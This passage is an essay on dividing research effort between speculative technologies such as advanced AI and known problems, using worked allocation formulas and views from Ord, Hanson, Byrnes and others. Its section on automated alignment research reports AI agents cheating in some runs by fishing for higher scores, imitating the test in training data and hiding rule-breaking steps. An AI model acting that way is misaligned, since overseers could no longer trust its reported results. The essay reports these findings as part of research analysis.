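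The early groups seem to have caused part of this growth. Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder, says that its informal conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to make AI risk a priority. But it also thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject and afraid of being associated with it. MIRI itself credits ChatGPT with much of the change in public opinion after 2022. Attention and money would have arrived late even without the early groups, as Wei Dai had expected, but experienced people could not have, so Hanson's doubts about building a field early seem weakest to me on this point.

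The serious objection to the early groups is that they may have hastened the technology they feared. MIRI set out in 2000 to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, because it assumed that a more intelligent machine would be more moral, and changed its mind around 2003. The founders of DeepMind met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through MIRI's annual conference. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman enjoys teasing his critics, so he may have been exaggerating. Learning from human preferences also helped turn a clumsy text predictor into a product with hundreds of millions of users. Christiano has replied that others would have made such products soon anyway.

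Even a small acceleration could lose the field a lot of research, because it removes time at the end, when the field is biggest and knows most about the design. Suppose the field spends $120 million in the last year before a dangerous system arrives. Bringing that date forward by a month removes $10 million of research, more than the whole field spent in 2017. An early group spending $2 million a year could do more harm this way than its research could make up for. Nobody has a good estimate of the acceleration, but it belongs in c when people work out whether early work was worthwhile.

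### How people justify preparing now

Developers of AI still have to prepare for systems that don't exist yet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind approaches this. The paper uses the term "evidence dilemma", as Bengio and colleagues do, but applies it more to research than to regulation. Some harms would be so severe that a developer has to work out how to prevent them before there is clear evidence that AI systems could cause them.

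They concentrate on risks where they can foresee how the necessary abilities might arise, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later. They consider systems that are trained much as today's are and that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental work. They think such systems could plausibly exist by 2030, so they favour safeguards that developers can add quickly to current training methods. They acknowledge that a more theoretical approach might give stronger guarantees, but doubt that it would be ready in time.

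This plan raises f by betting on one form. It also depends on progress being fairly continuous, meaning that a modest increase in computing power and research doesn't suddenly produce a vastly more capable system. Shah and colleagues say that progress could be continuous in this sense and still be very fast by the calendar. If AI systems speed up AI research, people may have only weeks between one level of ability and the next, so AI systems would have to do some of the safety work themselves. That is reasonable, but the plan is weakest when people would have the least time to come up with another. Unlike an outside funder, Google DeepMind also helps to decide how soon the technology arrives, so it could answer the dilemma partly by slowing down.

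Steven Byrnes is less optimistic about what anyone can prepare. He used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built equipment for nuclear missiles and a space probe. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* he lists what such engineers do. They work out exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They model how it works, from the tolerances of individual parts to overall performance, and run tests that produce enough data to show where the model is wrong. They assemble the device with extreme care, and their organisation investigates every fault and near miss. His colleagues' component for the Parker Solar Probe worked the first time it entered the Sun's outer atmosphere, although nobody could have tried it there beforehand.

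Most of these practices need a design. Byrnes asks what the specification would be for an AI system that founds and runs an innovative company. Nobody could have written one for Jeff Bezos in 1994, because much of Amazon's later business didn't exist even as an idea. Some readers replied that engineers could specify what the system must never do. One gave the example of a device that must not be struck by lightning, for which being outdoors in a thunderstorm already counts as a failure. Byrnes thinks this is worth attempting, but says that a clever system will find loopholes in a list of prohibitions, and that nobody knows how to make it reliably follow their intent.

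Another reader suggested making AI systems extremely reliable at narrow tasks first. Byrnes compared this to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast through cold rain. Its record on the track is little evidence of how it will handle the rain unless somebody understands how the car works. The organisational practices are the ones a company can adopt before it knows what kind of AI it will build. It can hire people who care about getting things right, pay outsiders to attack its systems and investigate near misses. Byrnes doubts that the existing companies have the culture or the time for them.

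### Why one case can't settle it

From this record, I would put f highest for people who understood the problem and for general warnings, and lowest for mathematics that assumed designers would choose how a machine reasons. A high f did not always make the work valuable. The warnings applied to almost every kind of system, but most of them would have been just as useful if they had come later. Training people took years and was useful under every design, so the case for starting it early is stronger.

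But f is a probability, and AI has so far taken only one path. If engineers had reached today's abilities with hand-designed reasoning systems, MIRI's theory might have been essential and learning from human preferences of minor importance. Suppose that theoretical programmes of this kind fit the eventual technology either 60% of the time or 10% of the time, and that both rates seem equally likely at first. After seeing one programme that didn't fit, a funder should lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 31%, which is a real change but far from enough to rule that rate out.

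The successes aren't independent cases either. The same few people wrote *Concrete Problems*, developed learning from preferences and founded the organisations that now use both, and all of this work proved useful because neural networks kept improving. If that progress had stalled in 2017, most of these successes would not have happened.

Byrnes also doubts that the systems he worries about will be language models, because language models struggle with very long contexts and don't keep learning as people do. If he's right, people in 2026 still don't know what form the technology will take, and some of the methods that work well on today's systems may not suit the ones he worries about.

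## Dividing effort between unknown technologies and known problems

The most dangerous AI systems may not resemble today's, so a funder has to decide how much to spend preparing for them without knowing whether the work will apply. The test for early work shows whether a project is worth its cost, but not how to choose between a speculative project and one on a known problem when both pass and need the same researchers.

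How much effort each problem should get depends on diminishing returns. The first few people to study a neglected problem can take the most promising questions, leaving less promising ones for those who join later. A funder should therefore compare how much one more researcher would add on each problem, which can differ greatly from how important the problems are. If another year of work would prevent 3 units of loss on one problem and 1 on another, moving a researcher from the second to the first for a year prevents 2 more units of loss. The funder should keep moving people until another year of work would add the same on both problems, a condition economists call equal marginal value.

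### A worked split

Suppose that the value of work on a problem equals a weight, which reflects how much early work could achieve there, times the natural logarithm of the effort. Every doubling of effort then adds the same amount, and the last year of work adds roughly the weight divided by the total number of years. The last year adds the same to each problem when effort is in proportion to weight, so

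share of effort = weight of the problem ÷ sum of all the weights

The unknown technology in the earlier example had p = 0.2, f = 0.25 and B − L = 40, which gives a weight of 0.2 × 0.25 × 40 = 2. Suppose that a known problem, such as a disease that is already spreading, has a weight of 6. The technology should then get 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, and the disease 75%. Out of 80 researcher-years, that is 20 for the technology and 60 for the disease, and the last year adds about 0.1 to either. The split changes a lot with fit:

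| Fit (f) | Weight of the unknown technology | Share | Researcher-years out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 25% | 20 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 14% | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 6% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1% | 1 |

Small errors in dividing the budget do little harm. If the right figure is 20 researcher-years and the funder gives the technology 15, the effect is about the same as cutting one researcher-year from the budget. Giving it only 5 is like cutting 13. It is therefore worth finding out whether f is closer to 0.25 or 0.05, but hardly worth debating whether the share should be 20% or 25%.

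The logarithm implies that going from one researcher to two is worth as much as going from 50 to 100, and that the first small amount of effort is enormously valuable. As a result, the formula never gives a share of zero, however unlikely the technology is. It assigns 6% of effort to work whose f is 0.05, even though a study with that fit was not worth its cost in the option-value example.

A more realistic version adds one to the number of researcher-years before taking the logarithm, which limits the value of the first year. If the disease gets n researcher-years, the last one then adds about 6/(n + 1). At an f of 0.25, the funder should give the technology nothing until the disease has two researcher-years, because only then does another year on the disease add less than 2. At an f of 0.05, the disease should get 14 researcher-years before the technology gets any. By this version, a foundation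 that can pay for only one researcher should choose the known problem if nobody else is working on either.

Other people are usually working on these problems already. The rule applies to everyone's combined effort, so a small funder should compare what others are doing with the best total split and help fill the gap. A funder with five researcher-years to add should give them all to the technology if others already devote 75 to the disease and 5 to the technology, but none if others devote 50 to the disease and 30 to the technology.

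The right share is also zero if late effort would do as well as early effort, or if nothing done now could fit the technology that eventually arrives. Some projects achieve nothing below a certain size. Half a vaccine trial, for example, protects nobody, so a funder who can't afford the whole trial should spend the money elsewhere. Here it makes more sense to compare whole projects than to ask what one more researcher would add.

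### Effort in proportion to probability

In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson said that people should write down possible futures, divide their effort in proportion to how likely each one is, and then add "some kicker for extremity of consequences". He would keep this adjustment small because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is until they have explored it. The adjustment also has to account for how much early action could change the outcome, which is also uncertain. A small adjustment seems sensible, since people who are frightened of an outcome tend to give too little weight to how unlikely it is.

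With the logarithm, Hanson's starting point is exactly right if the scenarios differ only in probability, but they usually differ in fit as well. Suppose one scenario has a 40% chance and early work on it has an f of 0.05, while another has a 10% chance and an f of 0.5. The first scenario would get 80% of the effort based on probability alone, but only 29% once each probability is multiplied by f.

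Hanson criticizes AI researchers less than the tens or hundreds of thousands of people who think about the future in their spare time. He thinks far too many of them focus on AI risk, which they can do little about. He also doubts that AI deserves much extra weight. He argues that human values have changed enormously over history and could change just as much in the future without AI.

Robin Hanson suggested a book about the future in which AI risk would be one chapter out of twenty. A critic, writing in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, could not think what the other nineteen would be. The critic saw two main possibilities, that technological development halts forever or that AGI becomes central to everything afterwards, and the second seemed more likely. Hanson would probably want at least one chapter on copying human brains into computers, the subject of his book *The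 Age of Em*.

Counting chapters is a poor way to apply Hanson's rule, because anyone can change the count by splitting a scenario in two. Dividing effort in proportion to probability avoids this problem, since the two halves have the same total probability as the original. So the disagreement between the critic and Hanson is about how likely advanced AI is to dominate the future, and how soon.

### Extra weight on scenarios without warning

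The logarithm can also show how far to favour scenarios without warning, given that a warning would attract help later. Suppose a funder has 80 researcher-years to allocate now, and the technology has a 10% chance of arriving without warning and a 90% chance of arriving after one. If nobody else ever helped, and early work fitted both scenarios equally well, the funder would use the logarithm to assign eight researcher-years to the first scenario and 72 to the second.

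If a warning would bring in another 200 researcher-years in time to be useful, the best split of today's 80 becomes 28 for the scenario without warning and 52 for the scenario with one. If the warning would bring in 1,000, all 80 should go to the scenario without warning, even though it is only one-ninth as likely.

These numbers depend on late researchers being as useful as early ones. If the work has steps that must be done in order, some of it has to start now even when a warning is likely. If early work is only a quarter as likely to fit the scenario without warning, that scenario's share falls from 80 years to about 29, with 1,000 years of later help in the other scenario. That is still far more than a tenth of the budget. I think this argument justifies shifting substantial effort towards sudden scenarios, but people who make it need to explain what useful work they could do for a system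 that arrives without warning.

### A portfolio across arrival dates

Another way to divide effort is by when the technology might arrive. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines for transformative AI. He uses the term to mean roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away.

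Even people known for predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon give a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives 2030 as his median for AI that matches top human experts at almost all mental work. Ord reads his forecast as a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that. A plan that prepared only for arrival in the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

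Ord recommends preparing somewhat more for AI to arrive early, since that is when people would be least prepared. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this, while people who already work on AI risk may do too much and end up betting on an early date. If AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the main technology and the balance between the United States and China could all be different. Plans that depend on who holds power today would be worth much less, while new research fields and organisations would have had time to grow.

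Ord gives the example of a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He now regards it as one of the best things he has done.

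The 80% figure is probably a little too high, because a book keeps influencing people for years after it is published. Ord gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2038, when a book started in 2026 might still be gaining readers. He also points out that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

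Ord describes a portfolio for a whole community. One researcher can't divide a PhD among several possible futures, and would do better to specialise in whichever part of the portfolio others are neglecting.

### Resilience without a forecast

All of these rules require probabilities. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers can use records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

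Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit damage when something unexpected happens. Many of the measures they favour are what they call "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be like. These include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

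Some choices require a view of the future, though. Making powerful models freely available would spread the means of defence and reduce the power of a few companies, which helps if AI is an ordinary technology. If AI becomes far more capable than people, the same policy could make it impossible to control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise between the two views will work here, and advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course. Dividing the money in the right proportions therefore isn't always enough, because two well-funded programmes can work against each other.

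Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish risks that research can settle from risks that it can't. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor place catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, in the same category. They think research can show whether the assumptions behind it hold for real systems. That is a good reason to fund some research on it, even for a government that expects the true risk to be zero.

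A government that refuses to estimate probabilities must still divide its budget. Money for an early-warning system could have paid for malaria nets, so even "no regret" policies have a cost. If the government spends $10 million on one and $1 billion on the other, it has in effect given them weights. Resilience depends on people being able to recover from the first shock. Where they can, resilience is probably the best use of money for someone who distrusts every forecast, because it is useful for almost any form a technology could take.

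### What to leave to future AI systems

Some people think the only thing to work on today is alignment, which means making AI systems do what people want, and would leave most other preparation to AI itself. They argue that if AI systems become much more capable than people, aligned systems could solve the remaining problems better than anyone can now, while those problems would hardly matter if the systems were not aligned.

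MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it is often right to wait. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which would make some current work obsolete. For example, people who search for new drugs by hand may find them only a few years before much faster AI searches would have. But MacAskill and Moorhouse identify three kinds of work that shouldn't wait.

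Some problems will arrive before AI can help with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or company, and would then control the more powerful systems that might have restored the balance of power. AI could also damage public debate before anyone can use it to repair the damage.

Some opportunities will close early. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years. Other work, such as negotiating a treaty or training officials, takes years however clever the adviser is. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years, with scientists working ten times as fast. About 200 days would then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and President Kennedy,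 still working at his normal speed, would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has the most powerful AI, that country has little reason to share power.

Finally, work done now can make AI help available sooner. Researchers can collect data to train useful AI tools, and governments can change rules that prevent officials from using the best models for sensitive work. If progress is very fast, getting this help even a few months earlier could be extremely valuable.

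MacAskill and Moorhouse think work on nanotechnology can mostly wait, because they expect it to arrive late in the period of rapid progress, when AI could already help design safeguards. In the test for early work, L would be close to B, as it was for the nanotechnology guidelines of 2000. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still have a few people become experts in nanotechnology, because it could affect other problems.

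The weakness of this test is that people must guess the order in which technologies will arrive, though this is easier than guessing dates. If nanotechnology came before trustworthy AI advice, it would be one of the problems that can't wait. The test also assumes that the eventual AI help will be reliable, and researchers began to get some evidence about that in 2026.

### Automated research as late effort

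AI systems that do safety research could make a late start much more productive. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested such systems on ten known failures of language models, including deception, flattery of users, social bias and violations of privacy. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and saw how the model's score changed. The agent could then build on methods that had worked for the others.

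The best methods reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each designing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea gave no better results than letting them choose their own direction.

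The agents were also cheap. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in model fees, excluding hardware. One researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't see their results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150, so luck raised it somewhat. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model. The monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, some made training data that imitated the test, and some hid steps that broke the rules.

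A more basic limit is that these failures already had good tests. Someone had to work out how to measure deception before an agent could spend two days reducing it. When the agents could practise on only one test for a failure, their methods did not generalise.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain why other parts of the research may be much harder to automate. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new system is safe to release. Training AI to please human judges on these tasks would teach it to make the mistakes judges are least likely to notice. Its mistakes may also be unlike human ones, and many copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake.

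A mistaken assumption shared by several tests can ruin a safety assessment, even if each test looks sound. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if all three rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that would make them all miss the flaw if it were wrong, the chance rises to just over 5%. An assessor who overlooked the shared assumption would understate the danger by a factor of about 50.

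In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that with a dangerous AI system, people might discover the error only after releasing it. They argue this without measuring how often automated research goes wrong in this way. The experiment by Chen and colleagues does not contradict them, because its agents worked on problems where a test could settle whether a method had succeeded.

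So L is probably rising for failures that people can measure. If automated research raised L from 60 to 80 in the worked example, the weight of early work would fall from 2 to 1 and its share from 25% to 14%. For tasks that people can't judge, there is little reason yet to change the estimate. Early research should therefore shift from fixing failures that already have good tests to developing tests for failures that lack them.

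Two other things limit what AI can do when work is left until late. The agents got quick results because each trial took half an hour, but they could do little to speed up a treaty negotiation or a study of how people behave over several years. A developer may also be unable to use its best automated researchers in an emergency. If it pauses its most capable models because they have misbehaved, as OpenAI did in September 2026, those models can't help fix the problem.

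### Whether future risks crowd out present harms

Many critics think that work on future AI draws attention away from the harm AI already does. A job applicant whom an algorithm unfairly rejects gains nothing from a study of superintelligence. Nordmann made a similar complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology. Critics add that researchers who predict catastrophe from AI help companies advertise how powerful their products are.

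There is some evidence of crowding out among specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on what models could do, while little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use them. They also worry that treating bioterrorism as an AI problem draws effort away from measures that would work against any attacker, such as restricting access to dangerous materials. Hanson's observation about futurists also suggests crowding out. But these are the impressions of people who want the effort to go elsewhere, and none of them shows that the missing research would have happened without AI safety research.

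The evidence on public opinion suggests otherwise. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more. This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weak evidence about how grants, regulators' time and PhD students' careers are divided, because these are harder to expand than worry. A better test of crowding out would be to check whether foundations that began funding work on advanced AI then gave less to work on existing systems.

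Lazar would have researchers start from today's institutions, suppose that AI systems gain some plausible new ability, and look for particular dangers and opportunities. He rejects the idea that researchers should deal only with current harms. He also criticises those who consider only the worst outcomes, because they offer no guidance for the more likely futures in which people survive and society changes a great deal. The research he proposes can address a present problem and a future one together. For instance, a few large companies already control the platforms on which people shop and communicate, and they could become more powerful still if they also supply the AI agents that act for their users.

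Lazar's approach works best when the future technology is close to what people can already see. For more radical AI, he suggests something like standard operating procedures, which people could adapt at short notice once they knew more. These would take little early effort, but their usefulness would depend on how closely the new systems resembled the old ones.

### Work that serves both aims

A project that helps with both present and future problems can be better than a specialised one even if it is less effective at each. With the split in the worked example, the last researcher-year adds about 0.1 whichever problem it goes to. A year of joint work that is 60% as effective on each problem adds about 0.06 to both, or 0.12 in total. Joint work is better at the margin whenever it is more than half as effective as specialised work on each problem.

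Several of the measures already mentioned probably meet this standard. A system for reporting AI incidents can record an unfair hiring program now and an agent that escapes its test environment later. Whistleblower protections apply to both. The harness that Chen and colleagues built worked on social bias and privacy as well as on deception and attempts to gain power, so improving such tools could help people on both sides of the dispute.

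Supporters of a speculative project have an incentive to say that it also helps with a known problem. A funder can check this by asking someone who works only on the known problem whether they would pay for half of the project. If they wouldn't, the project is probably less useful for that problem than its supporters think.

### When to expand, redirect or stop

Tewari's advice to state in advance what would expand or end a pilot applies to a whole speculative programme. The most useful observations are those that change one of the numbers in the test for early work:

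| Observation | What changes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype appears in the expected form | p and f rise | Expand, and complete the safeguard |
| Developers settle on a different form | f falls | Move people to the new form and end work on the old one |
| A trial shows that a late remedy would be quick | L rises | Shrink to a small group that keeps watch |
| A warning brings in many new researchers | Another year of the same work adds less | Move to whatever the newcomers neglect |
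| The period ends and nothing has arrived | p falls for the original forecast | End the programme unless a new case justifies it |

In the worked split, if developers settle on a different form and f drops from 0.25 to 0.05, the programme should release 15 of its 20 researcher-years. If a fitting prototype appears and both p and f come close to 1, the weight rises from 2 to nearly 40 and the programme's share to about 87%, or 70 of the 80 researcher-years, though by then the work is targeted.

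Years without an arrival are also evidence. Suppose the 20% chance of arrival is spread evenly over twenty years. If nothing has arrived after ten, the chance for the remaining ten is about 11%, and the share of effort should fall from 25% to about 16%. Supporters should write down the end date at the beginning, because they may be tempted to restart the twenty years each time somebody asks. They should also publish the whole range of possible dates. Ord warns that if people hear only one year, they will treat the forecast as false when that year passes, even if the forecaster always thought a later date more likely.

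Gradual progress makes it harder to know when to expand, because no single step looks alarming. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. But the companies have the data, so outsiders can't check METR's guess about the speed-up at Anthropic. A trigger would be more useful if the companies had agreed beforehand to let an independent group measure it.

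Hanson has said his view would be influenced by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or by signs that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important part of their design. He also suggested tracking how many American jobs machines take over. The first two bear on whether progress comes in large jumps, and the third on how much progress has already been made, so they could change both the size of a programme and the kind of scenario it prepares for.

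Lazar thinks work on the ethics of transformative AI is feasible or urgent only if the technology will be relevantly similar to today's systems and will arrive in a world much like today's. A funder who accepts this could review both conditions every year to decide whether to continue the work. A new design that had little in common with language models would be a reason to end most of the detailed work, even if it also made transformative AI seem closer. The funder might then need to spend more on the problem as a whole while closing most of its existing projects.

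Work on known problems needs stopping rules too. Suppose a foundation pays chemists to search for drugs by hand, and AI begins to do it far faster. The chemists' work would lose most of its value even though the disease remained. The foundation could notice this sooner if it asked the chemists, as it asks its speculative researchers, what would make their project pointless.
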